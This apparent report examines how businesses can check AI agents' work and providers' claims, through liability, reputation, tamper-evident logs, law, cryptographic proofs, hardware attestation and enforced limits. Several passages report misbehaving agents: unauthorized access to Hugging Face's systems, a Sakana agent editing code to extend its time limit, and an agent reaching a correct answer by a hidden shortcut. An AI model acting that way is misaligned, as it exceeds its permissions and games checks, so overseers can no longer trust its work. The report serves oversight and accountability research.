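Catalini and colleagues expect that as agents become cheap to run, companies will compete to sell an "indemnified outcome", meaning finished work with a promise to pay if it fails. The research firm, for example, could sell its cargo-bike report with cover for losses caused by wrong figures. To do this profitably, a company needs enough capital to pay claims and enough reliable data to check its agents' work cheaply.

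In this model, a company chooses how much to spend on checks by weighing that cost against its expected liability. That liability depends on how many agents the company runs, what share of their work goes unchecked, how far unchecked agents stray from what people want, and how much the company must pay for the damage.

In a simplified case, a company runs 1,000 tasks, one unchecked task in ten fails, and each failure costs the company $50. With no checks, it expects to lose $5,000. Checking half of the tasks costs $1,000 and saves $2,500, so the checks are worthwhile. If each failure costs the company only $10, the same checks save $500, which is less than they cost, and the company drops them. As the company's cost per failure approaches zero, its spending on checks falls to the minimum and the public bears the risk.

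This argument is theoretical, and it does not remove the need to oversee the process. An insurer needs to know how an agent works before it can set a sensible premium, and Catalini and colleagues advise companies to invest heavily in tools for observing their agents. Liability moves the choice of checks from a regulator to a company with its own money at stake, which answers the worry about frozen methods.

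### Reputation as a substitute for liability

Reputation could discipline sellers more cheaply than liability, since nobody has to sue. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* models a customer who leaves for good after the first wrong answer, so the company running the agent will pay for a check only if it costs no more than the future profit it protects. Suppose a customer is worth $100 in future profit, which the company discounts by 5 percent because it comes later. The company would then pay up to $9.50 for a check that lowers the chance of an error from 20 to 10 percent.

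The model predicts more checking and higher prices where more customers have a lot to lose from an error, as in law and medicine. In its numerical example, when fewer than about 26 percent of customers have that much to lose, companies use a cheap AI model with a 20 percent error rate and check its answers. Above that level, they switch to a more expensive model with a 13 percent error rate.

All of this assumes that customers notice every error. If they noticed only one in ten, the check worth $9.50 would be worth about 95 cents. An agent that opened a forbidden file and returned a correct answer would lose no business.

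The 2011 experiment gives little evidence that reputation improves service, even when customers notice failures. When customers and sellers were paired at random and neither rule applied, letting customers recognize sellers raised the share who trusted them enough to buy from 45 to 63 percent, but sellers undertreated about as often as before. Customers knew only their own history with each seller, so public ratings might work better.

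Artola Velasco and colleagues also doubt that reputation is enough to keep AI providers honest. They point out that well-known carmakers falsified emissions data, and that a growing number of AI providers are small companies with less reputation to lose.

### Harm that produces no claim

Liability has a similar weakness when harm stays hidden. In the earlier example, the research firm expected to pay $100 for each unchecked report. If only one faulty report in fifty leads to a claim, the expected payment falls to $2, and the firm no longer has a reason to spend $5 on a check.

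Courts could make up for this by awarding fifty times the loss, or $15,000 per claim, which would bring the expected cost back to $100. But they would need a good estimate of how many cases go undetected. Multiplying damages also has no effect if no case is ever discovered, which is quite possible when an agent reads a file and its correct report shows no sign of it. How much this gap matters depends on how often agents reach good results by forbidden means.

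Higher damages also make it more likely that the firm cannot pay. A firm with $1 million in assets can lose no more than that, even if its agent causes a $10 million data leak, so it has reason to take only as much care as a $1 million leak would justify. Governments can require insurance, as many do for drivers. The insurer then has a reason to inspect the firm's methods, but only for risks on which it expects to pay claims.

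The people named in the retailer's customer file have no contract with the research firm, but legislators can give such outsiders a claim. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, entitles people to compensation from organizations that harm them by breaking its rules on personal data. Such a claim concerns how the agent worked, though, and the people in the file can bring one only if they find out that the agent opened it, which they can't learn from the finished report.

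### When two products are identical

A strict defender of judging results might reply that nothing is missing. On this view, the two cargo-bike reports are the same product because they match word for word, so the law should treat them alike. International trade law contains a long dispute over this argument.

Trade rules forbid countries from treating imported goods less favorably than "like" domestic goods. In 1991, a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main world trade treaty, ruled against a United States ban on Mexican tuna caught with nets that killed dolphins. The panel reasoned that the equal-treatment rule concerned tuna as a product, and that the fishing method did not change the tuna. Supporters of this distinction between products and production methods fear that, without it, any country could shut out imports by objecting to how they were made.

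Later rulings left more room for concerns about process. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals body considered a United States ban on shrimp caught in ways that endangered sea turtles. It accepted that such a ban could qualify for an exception for protecting natural resources, but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It upheld a revised version in 2001.

In *Preferences for Processes* (2004), the legal scholar Douglas Kysar criticized how consumer policy used the same distinction. Policymakers had treated product safety as a proper concern of buyers while dismissing concerns about working conditions or environmental damage. Kysar argued that preferences about how goods are made deserve to be taken seriously, partly because people use their purchases to act on public concerns. The bicycle maker has a similar interest if it does not want to pay for work that intrudes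 on other people's records.

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter also mention dolphin-friendly tuna, but they exclude such goods because their experiment needed customers who could see whether the seller had solved their problem. Their evidence for liability therefore applies to wrong sales figures that the analyst eventually notices, but not to breaches of the order to stay out of customer records.

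## The case for keeping records of what agents do

Liability does little for the retailer because the retailer never learns that the agent opened its customer file. Supporters of record-keeping argue that most process properties can be checked if software records every step of a run and an authorized person can read the record. In the rule-breaking run, the record would contain an entry for the opened file and a token count for each step, but no entry for a search of a second database.

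A record of an agent's steps can reveal that it reached a correct answer by a faulty method. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, describes scientists in a biology laboratory who test AI agents on routine analysis. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first counted it as a success. When they reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to stand for all of them, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. They could not have found this shortcut by checking the answer alone, though one laboratory's experience can't show how common such shortcuts are.

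Records also help people work out who should answer for something that has visibly gone wrong. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article in the legal magazine Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce scrutiny. They start from a series of incidents in 2026. In the best known, OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorized access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

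Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to the common description of those agents as having "gone rogue" because it draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible. A log of only the agents' actions would have the same flaw, so a useful record should also cover what people told the agents to do and what people allowed them to access.

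### What a useful record holds

The table lists the main contents of a full record and what each would reveal about the rule-breaking run.

| Contents | What they would reveal |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The analyst's order to stay out of customer records, and the research firm's standing instructions |
| Context | All the text the model received at each step, including text from the customer file |
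| Tool calls | A request to open the file, and no search of a second database |
| Data returned | The names and purchases that came back |
| Permissions in force | Whether the agent's account could open the file, and whether anyone had authorized it |
| Approvals | Who agreed to an action, and what they could see at the time |
| Usage | The model, its effort setting and the tokens used at each step |

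Permissions are easy to leave out, but the other entries can be hard to interpret without them. Opening the retailer's file, for example, could be a breach or routine work, depending on whether the retailer had consented by then. Passi and Singh mention an agent from Sakana AI that ran scientific experiments under a time limit. When some experiments ran over, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit. If the log didn't include the limit, that edit would look like ordinary programming.

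It is also harder to prove that something did not happen. One entry is enough to show that the agent opened a file, but the research firm needs a complete log to show that it opened no customer files, since a missing entry could have been for one of them. Likewise, if the software logs only some searches, the lack of an entry for a second search is weak evidence that the agent skipped that check.

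A record can include the model's reasoning as well as its actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, found that monitors with access only to a model's reasoning did surprisingly well compared with monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Monitors with access to everything the model wrote generally did best. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes readable reasoning as fragile, partly because some promising training methods could make it less useful for oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring also warns that some of the most useful techniques could degrade as AI develops. A log of tool calls is less exposed to this risk, because the ordinary software that carries out each call also records it.

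Asking the agent to explain itself afterward is a poor substitute for either kind of record. Passi and Singh note that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

### Where to record a run

The provider's servers receive everything the model reads and produce everything it writes, so they can record the full context, the hidden reasoning and the token count. But the provider sees a tool call and its result only as text, so it can't tell whether the research firm's software ran a search. If the model writes a short program that opens 500 files and returns one total, the provider receives the program and the total, but none of the files.

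The research firm's software sits between the model and its tools, so it can record the instructions, permissions and approvals along with each call and result. This is probably the best place to check the analyst's three instructions. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source package that works at this point, logging an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. But the firm's software cannot record hidden reasoning, and it depends on the provider for the token count. *Rogue AI agents* makes a similar point about the calculations inside a model. With most commercial models, a business can inspect the outputs, tool calls and logs, but has to trust the provider about the rest. The firm's log can also miss the 500 files. Unless the computer logs each file access separately, the record will show only that a program ran.

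The system the agent contacts, such as the shared drive or a licensed database, can log every request that reaches it, including requests missing from the research firm's log. But it usually records only an account, a time and an item. If five agents and a bookkeeper share one account, the drive's log will not show which of them opened the file. It also omits the agent's instructions and what happened to the data afterward.

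Companies can cover more of a run by comparing logs from different places. If the research firm's log shows a search of the second database at 10:04 and the database company's log does not, one of them is wrong. However, Passi and Singh found that even within one agent system, the records are scattered across plans, action traces, tool calls, memory and context. Matching them with another company's logs would require accurate clocks and a run number that both companies record.

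### How a hash chain exposes later changes

The research firm controls its own log, so a client might suspect it of editing entries after a complaint. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A *hash* is a short code calculated from text. The same text always gives the same code, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the previous entry's hash. The computer calculates the new entry's hash from the whole entry, including the previous hash. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones.

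| Entry | Action | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched database A | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Opened customer file | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | Wrote report | b93a | 20f5 |

Suppose the firm later changes entry 2 to "Searched database B". Anyone who recalculates that entry's hash gets a different code, say 51d8, which doesn't match the b93a stored in entry 3. The firm can put 51d8 into entry 3 instead, but that changes entry 3's hash from 20f5 to, say, 8ea2. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of 20f5 can tell that the firm rewrote it.

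Zorz explains that the chain therefore needs a witness outside the firm's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. A witness holding "3 entries, 20f5" could detect the edit, and would also notice if the firm deleted entry 2 and resealed the other two. A witness run by the firm would prove nothing to its clients. The firm can still rewrite its newest entries until the witness next stores a hash, which gives it up to an hour if the witness stores one hourly.

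A hash chain protects honest records against later tampering, but neither the chain nor the witness can show that an entry was true or that the log was complete when the software wrote it. Every hash would still match if the software had recorded "Searched database B" from the start or had recorded nothing, so matching hashes are not enough to show that a company's own records deserve trust.

Few companies use the package so far. Its developer, Brian Kuan, told Zorz that the adopters are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out. Kuan expects sellers of agents to volunteer to keep logs they can't secretly edit, because such logs help them win customers. Kuan also says that one industry standard, AIUC-1, now requires tamper-evident logs. Kuan plans to fund the work by selling a witness service, and so has a commercial interest in the forecast about sellers.

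### More than anyone can read

The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, Hugging Face reported that reconstructing them by hand was impractical and that it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. At one action a minute, a reviewer would need about 37 eight-hour days.

Even simple tasks can produce long records. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, so checking an answer of two city names would take about half an hour of reading. A firm that ran a thousand such tasks a day would need 500 hours of reading a day to review them all.

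How serious this is depends on the property. The research firm can check whether any run opened a customer file by searching its log for that folder, without reading anything else, and it can add up token counts automatically. Shortcuts are harder to find, because the reviewer has to know which steps the work required. The fly laboratory's lead researcher described one possible mistake in a task that labels when a fly's leg is on the ground. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program still runs without errors, and the graph looks plausible. A complete log would contain the mistake, but only a reader who knew about the two numbering systems would notice it.

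Passi and Singh consider it even harder to monitor an agent during a run, because the reviewer faces the same large volume of information while the agent keeps working and changing its plan. They recommend that developers show users a few well-chosen signals instead of a scrolling log. In the leg task, the researcher first looked at a graph of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something earlier in the analysis has gone wrong. For the analyst, a similar signal might be a list of the sources the agent has opened, with unlicensed ones highlighted. Passi and Singh also suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. The analyst could then click on a sales figure to check whether it had a second source.

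Many products rely on asking the user for permission instead. When OpenAI introduced its ChatGPT agent, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask before taking important actions. Passi and Singh argue that a pause button does not help someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. An approval in the log may show only that a hurried employee clicked "yes", and that employee may then take the blame for a failure others caused. They want organizations to give reviewers enough time and training, and to name people with the authority to stop a run.

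Unread records can still deter misconduct if people might search them later. Records are also likely to help reviewers detect misconduct, provided the reviewers know which rules applied.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed logging duties among the laws covered here, but they do not apply yet. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text as the EU amended it in July 2026. Article 12 requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 19, the companies that supply these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, set a different period. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty. Under Article 21(2), the authorities can see a supplier's logs if they give reasons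 for asking.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that other high-risk systems follow in 2028. Under Article 111(2), systems already on the market by the starting date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

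Many agents will fall outside these rules. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the Annex III areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. An agent that screens job applicants would probably need logs, but one that writes market reports on cargo bikes would not. The Act doesn't define "AI agent", and the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* calls the Commission's views on agents preliminary.

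Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves open much of what the logs must contain. It requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. Only certain biometric identification systems have a minimum list of what to record, which covers the time of each use, the database searched, the data that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not expressly require an entry for each file opened or each token billed.

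*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) compares US state laws in California, New York and Illinois. All three require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents, and Illinois also requires annual independent audits, but none specifies what evidence the developers must keep. An investigator could therefore receive a prompt report of an incident and find that the logs no longer exist.

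Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Passi and Singh advise organizations to secure access to the relevant logs, the right to an independent assessment, and clear terms on how long the seller keeps data before they adopt an agent, rather than rely on the seller's goodwill after an incident. The bicycle maker could ask the research firm for the same terms. The retailer has no part in that contract, and Article 21(2) gives authorities access to the logs but does not extend it to outsiders who suspect that an agent has read their files.

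### Which agent was it?

Proposals for such records predate most agents now on sale. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) suggested logging agents' activity and giving agents identifiers so that the people and systems they deal with could recognize them. The EU has since adopted the logging duties for high-risk systems. Identifiers have spread less, and most agents in the 2025 index had no published, stable identifier.

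The EU did adopt a more limited rule, which since 2 August 2026 has required suppliers to design interactive AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* points out that the rule doesn't cover an agent that communicates only with other machines. The rule therefore doesn't give a website notice when an agent visits, and a person who gets a notice learns only that they are dealing with AI, not which agent it is or who runs it.

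An agent's name alone might not identify who is responsible. *How to Count AIs* explains that agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and that a "single" agent is often several running copies of more than one model. If the research firm's agent starts three copies of itself to search for sales figures, and one of them opens the customer file, the log should identify the copy, the run it belonged to and the instruction that started it. Otherwise the firm may know that its agent opened the file but not which client's order led it to do so.

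### Private data inside the logs

A full record of the rule-breaking run would prove the intrusion, but it would also copy the names and purchases from the customer file and expose them to anyone who can read the log. It would contain trade secrets too, such as the research firm's standing instructions and extracts from the licensed databases. Providers have their own reason to withhold hidden reasoning, since competitors could use it to train rival models.

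Halo-record reduces the problem by storing hashes and redacted summaries instead of raw data. The retailer could hash its own copy of the file and check that the result matches the log entry, without the log revealing any names. However, the software finds sensitive details by looking for common formats, so it could miss a secret written in ordinary prose. Simple hashes also offer weak protection for short items. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all.

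Records can also serve purposes that the people in them never expected. Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, a podcast episode, gives the example of the suspicious activity reports that the US Treasury's financial crimes unit collects. The unit receives about 4 million a year and reads almost none of them, yet immigration agents search the database about a million times a year. This suggests that logs can be useful even when they go mostly unread, but it is also a reason to worry about keeping them. AI makes the worry more pressing because it can cheaply read what no human had time for.

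Showing each reader only the relevant entries would limit what the records expose. The analyst could see the sources and checks behind the report, and the retailer could see any access to its file. The AI Act already requires authorities to keep confidential the information they obtain from suppliers.

Deleting logs early protects privacy but destroys evidence. If an agent opens a customer file in January and the firm deletes the log in July, the firm won't be able to trace a leak the following January. Keeping logs for six months would satisfy the AI Act's general minimum, even though the Act requires suppliers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years.

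A compromise is to delete the full contents after a few months but keep a short entry for each action for several years, with its time, the account and a hash of the data. The hash chain would remain intact if the firm had calculated it from these short entries. The retailer could still trace the leak to a particular run, but could no longer tell which customers' names the model had read.

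## The case for technical proof and enforced limits

A hash-chained log can show that nobody edited an entry later, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. Supporters of technical proof don't want to depend on a company's word, so they want mathematics or protected hardware to confirm what an agent did, or a system that makes it impossible for the agent to break a rule. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) makes the strictest form of this argument. Customers of a hosted model receive only text, and Solberg argues that only a cryptographic proof lets anyone check how the provider produced it, at any later time and without the model.

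Four methods offer some kind of proof: signed receipts, attestation by protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs, and re-running a random sample of the work. Some take far more resources than others, and all of them still require trust in someone or something.

### Signed receipts

In a signed usage receipt, a provider states details of one request, such as which model it ran, how many tokens it counted and what it charged. The provider signs the receipt with a secret number, its private key, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If someone changes one digit of the token count, the check fails, and only the holder of the private key can produce a new signature that passes.

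A receipt therefore proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it. If the provider tells the research firm that a run used 2 million tokens and later bills for 3 million, the receipt settles the dispute, but it does not prove that the run used 2 million. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that a receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

Signing takes almost no time. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured about half a millisecond per receipt on a laptop, or three quarters of a millisecond when protected hardware held the key.

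### Attestation by protected hardware

Attestation is a signed statement from protected hardware identifying which program ran on it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system that combines Intel processors with Nvidia AI chips. The hardware encrypts the program's memory with keys that the computer's operator never holds, and it detects tampering. At launch, it takes a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Before sending any data, a customer can check whether the fingerprint matches that of the program they expected.

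Attestation can make a token count more credible. If the attested program runs the model, counts the tokens and signs the total, the provider's staff cannot change the number. The customer still needs someone to read the program and confirm that it counts correctly, because the fingerprint only identifies which program ran.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, found that on recent chips the method reduced the amount of work a well-configured system could handle by about 1 to 3 percent. Poorly chosen settings raised the loss to between 30 and 40 percent. They measured only this loss and assumed the hardware was secure. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

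Customers who rely on attestation trust the chip maker instead of the provider. Song notes that this means trusting the maker's keys and built-in software, and that the approach depends on particular chips. It doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which also run large models.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used. For a language model, those numbers are the weights, the billions of values that determine its behavior. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights without disclosing them. After answering a request, it produces a proof that a model with those weights turns the customer's prompt into that answer. The customer's computer then checks the proof.

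Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. The provider's software turns the claim "every step was correct" into a claim that two polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a customer who compares them at one point chosen at random from two billion has at most a one in two million chance of missing a difference. Real systems use much larger ranges, which makes missing a difference practically impossible.

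Producing the proof is the expensive part, although the cost has fallen quickly. zkLLM, a system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Solberg's system, Sable, proved a 32-billion-parameter model's work on 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on a single chip, for about 6.4 cents. Per parameter and token, that is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Sable's rate is roughly 2,650 tokens a minute, whereas *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a survey of proof costs, cites 86 to 174 for a leading system on one machine. Even so, Sable took 41 to 50 times as long to prove the work as the model took to run.

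Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced another system, FlashProve, the same month. Anthropic suggests such proofs could also help regulators verify limits on the pace of AI development. The table draws on Solberg's comparison of the two systems.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Qwen2.5-32B, with 32 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token |
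| What one proof covers | Every token of a reply, in sequences of up to 16,384 tokens | By default, the one token that follows a 1,024-token passage |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Size of the proof | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB |

Song reports that FlashProve's proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service needs to read the same text. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times. Anthropic has released the code. Sable is not strictly zero-knowledge, because its proofs reveal some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

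Sable and FlashProve also use modified versions of the models that work in whole numbers, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. AI chips normally round numbers as they go, so the order of additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000, but 4 + 4 + 1,000 gives 1,010. A busy server groups its calculations differently from an idle one, so the same prompt can produce different tokens.

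The provider has to serve this whole-number version to its customers, or the proof will not describe the answer they received. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the original's next token at 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text collection. The effect on useful work may be smaller than that suggests. Solberg found that whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a knowledge test and a mathematics test.

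With this kind of proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the provider's staff or the chip maker, but they still need to know that the published commitment belongs to the model they ordered. If the model's weights are public, anyone can check this by recalculating the commitment from the weights, but for a closed model, someone with access to the weights has to confirm it.

### Re-running a random sample

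At Sable's ratio, a run that cost the provider $2 in computation would cost $82 to $100 to prove. Proving only one run in a hundred would cut the average proving cost to $1 or less per run. Checking a random sample can therefore make expensive methods affordable. It also allows a simpler method, in which a second party repeats the run and compares the results.

Rounding makes exact comparison difficult. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, even though they had set it to always choose its top-ranked token.

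One verification method tolerates small differences in calculation. A model gives each possible next token a score, and the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, they add the same noise. Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 7.31 for "rose", 7.30 for "grew" and 2.10 for "fell". If the provider returned "grew", it probably just rounded differently, but rounding is unlikely to explain "fell".

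More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in tests. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the proper model from a cheaper version with weights compressed to 4 bits each. The provider does no extra computing. Verification also takes less work than the original run, because a model can process a finished text three to five times as fast as it can write one.

*MarginGate* (2026) indicates how much harmless variation a verifier must allow for. Across five models, changing the number of requests a server handled together altered about 0.3 to 1.3 percent of tokens. Providers may be able to eliminate this variation. *CoRun* (2026) describes a way of serving models that gave identical results for 32 prompts on each of three models, whether the server handled a prompt alone or with 31 others, though the answers were at most eight tokens long.

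Song notes that re-running requires the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of closed models don't have. A regulator or another trusted party would have to re-run the model for them. For an agent, the verifier would also need the result of every tool call, and would have to take those results from the transcript. Re-running could then confirm that the model generated a call to search a second database, but not that the search took place.

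*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the provider prove that sampled answers are genuine without handing over the model's weights. An auditor sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for proof afterward. If the provider cheats on a share *a* of its requests, and each check detects a cheated answer with probability *d*, the chance that *N* checks all miss the cheating is (1 − *ad*)^*N*. With cheating on 10 percent of requests and checks that detect only 1 percent of cheated answers, about 3,000 checks give a 95 percent chance of discovering it. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so they add very little work for a service that handles billions. *IMMACULATE* measured a slowdown of under 1 percent. The method covers inflated token counts as well as the substitution of cheaper models.

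By this formula, if one run in 10,000 opens a forbidden file, even a perfect check would need about 30,000 samples for the same 95 percent chance of catching one. Sampling is therefore better suited to a billing practice that affects many runs than to a rare intrusion. If a retailer's file was opened in an unsampled run, sampling would not reveal it.

A verifier can also sample parts of a single calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which the provider commits to every intermediate value inside the model. The verifier picks one output value at random and follows a random path back to the prompt, checking each value against the ones that feed into it. Checking isolated values worked poorly because differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers. The method cuts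 proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers only cases where the provider uses a model that behaves substantially differently from the promised one.

Song's system also samples parts of the calculation, but it keeps the weights, hidden prompts and hidden reasoning secret and lets the provider serve its normal model instead of a whole-number version. With the default settings, it draws 315 samples to show that less than half of the computation was wrong or missing. Showing that less than a tenth was wrong or missing takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

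### Checking which model answered

Which model did the work is a process property. Customers can partly test it without the provider's help by comparing the returned text with what the promised model would likely write. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several output-based checks and concluded that they make it difficult to detect when a provider has substituted another model. They suggested that protected hardware might provide stronger evidence.

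Honest providers run the same model with different settings and software, which makes it harder to tell when a provider has substituted another model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed to ignore such differences. It scores each answer by how unusual it would be for the promised model, and looks for individual answers that remain unusual whatever level of randomness the provider used. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. When a provider secretly answered a tenth of requests with another model, the test detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested.

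Those rates justify a closer look, but not an accusation. If 10 of 100 services were cheating, a test with these rates would flag about 7 of those 10 and up to 6 of the 90 honest ones. A service can also fail the test because of an unintended fault. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the company's models from choosing their most likely tokens. As a result, some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

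### Tying the bill to authorized calls

A bill for agent work can be wrong even if every receipt behind it is genuine. Suppose an agent makes two model calls, one costing $1 and the other $3. A broker, a company that passes calls on to providers, could bill for the $3 call twice and leave out the $1 call. Both lines on the bill would have a valid receipt and would add up to the $6 total, but the customer should have paid $4.

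Du and colleagues designed a system called TOKENPROV to prevent this. It links what the user authorized to the calls the agent made, the tokens the provider counted and the price the user paid.

The user first signs an authorization that lists the permitted models and pricing rules and sets limits on tokens, calls, retries and total spending. Whenever the agent needs the model, its software creates a record with a new call number tied to that authorization. The software and the broker both sign a record when the call passes between them, and the broker and the provider sign another when the call passes to the provider. This second signed record fixes the price list before the model runs, so nobody can choose a more expensive one afterward.

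The provider then runs the model and signs a receipt listing the charge and separate counts for different kinds of tokens, including hidden reasoning. At the end, the broker and the agent's software sign the final bill and post it to a ledger that allows additions but no changes.

An auditor checks a random sample of bills and any that a user disputes. Every call that a provider accepted must match exactly one receipt. In the example above, the $3 call would have two receipts and the $1 call none. The provider can also send the auditor its own copy of a signed record, which would expose a call the broker had left out.

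Finally, the auditor recalculates the price. In one demonstration, a question about the capital of France used 23 input tokens and 2 output tokens. Output tokens cost twice as much as input tokens, so the correct charge was 23 + (2 × 2) = 27 units.

Du and colleagues tested TOKENPROV on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using eight model calls per request. The service handled 94.4 to 107.4 percent as many requests per second with TOKENPROV as without it. The results above 100 percent probably reflect chance variation on shared chips. TOKENPROV added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request while the user waited. On the smallest model, where a request took about 19 seconds, that is roughly 0.3 percent of the total time.

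The researchers also submitted 1,600 manipulated bills and records with valid signatures, and the auditor rejected all of them. A simpler system that checked each signed record separately accepted the first manipulated bill in all 100 trials. A middle version that matched records across companies but had no further check on the provider also rejected all 1,600, so matching the records seems to have been enough to catch these manipulations.

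The speed figures come from tests with signed receipts, so they measure how long it takes to prove that a bill agrees with the provider's own token counts, not that those counts are true. To prove the counts are true, TOKENPROV allows a provider to use either attestation or a cryptographic proof of the whole call. The tested proofs covered the charges and the link to the right request but not the running of the model, and each took about 148 milliseconds to produce.

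Providers can put off producing these proofs until an auditor asks for them. The provider commits to the evidence in its receipt before it knows which bills the auditor will select, and can't change that evidence later. For a request with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the delay from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

### Limits that leave less to check

A system can also make some claims true in advance. In the rule-breaking run, the agent opened the retailer's customer file because its account could read everything on the shared drive. The research firm could instead create a new account for each run, let it read only the two licensed databases, and delete it afterward. The agent could not open the customer file through that account, so nobody would need to search the transcript to check whether it had.

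A gateway allows finer control. It is a program that all of an agent's data requests must pass through, because the agent's computer has no other outside connection and only the gateway has the passwords. The gateway checks each request against a set of rules, then forwards or blocks it. The rules can depend on what the agent asks for, so a gateway could allow monthly sales totals from a database but block customers' names.

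Gateways can also enforce steps that an agent might skip. The research firm could set its gateway to hold back the report until the agent had searched two databases for every sales figure, which would have stopped the run that broke the rule. The gateway would confirm that the searches took place, but not that the agent compared the results.

The bicycle maker would still have to trust the research firm to set up the accounts and the gateway as promised. Attestation could help, since a gateway on protected hardware could prove which version of the software and rules it was running.

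Spending caps are the simplest limit. Suppose the analyst pays $10 in advance and the service stops when the money runs out. The clean run finishes at $6, and the rule-breaking run stops at $10 instead of reaching $18. The run cannot cost the bicycle maker more than $10, and nobody needs a transcript, a token count or an auditor to confirm that. Because the cap limits money, it works even if the provider miscounts tokens, whereas a cap on tokens would depend on the provider's count.

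In TOKENPROV, the auditor checks the spending limit after the run, so a breach gives the user grounds to reject the bill but doesn't stop the agent.

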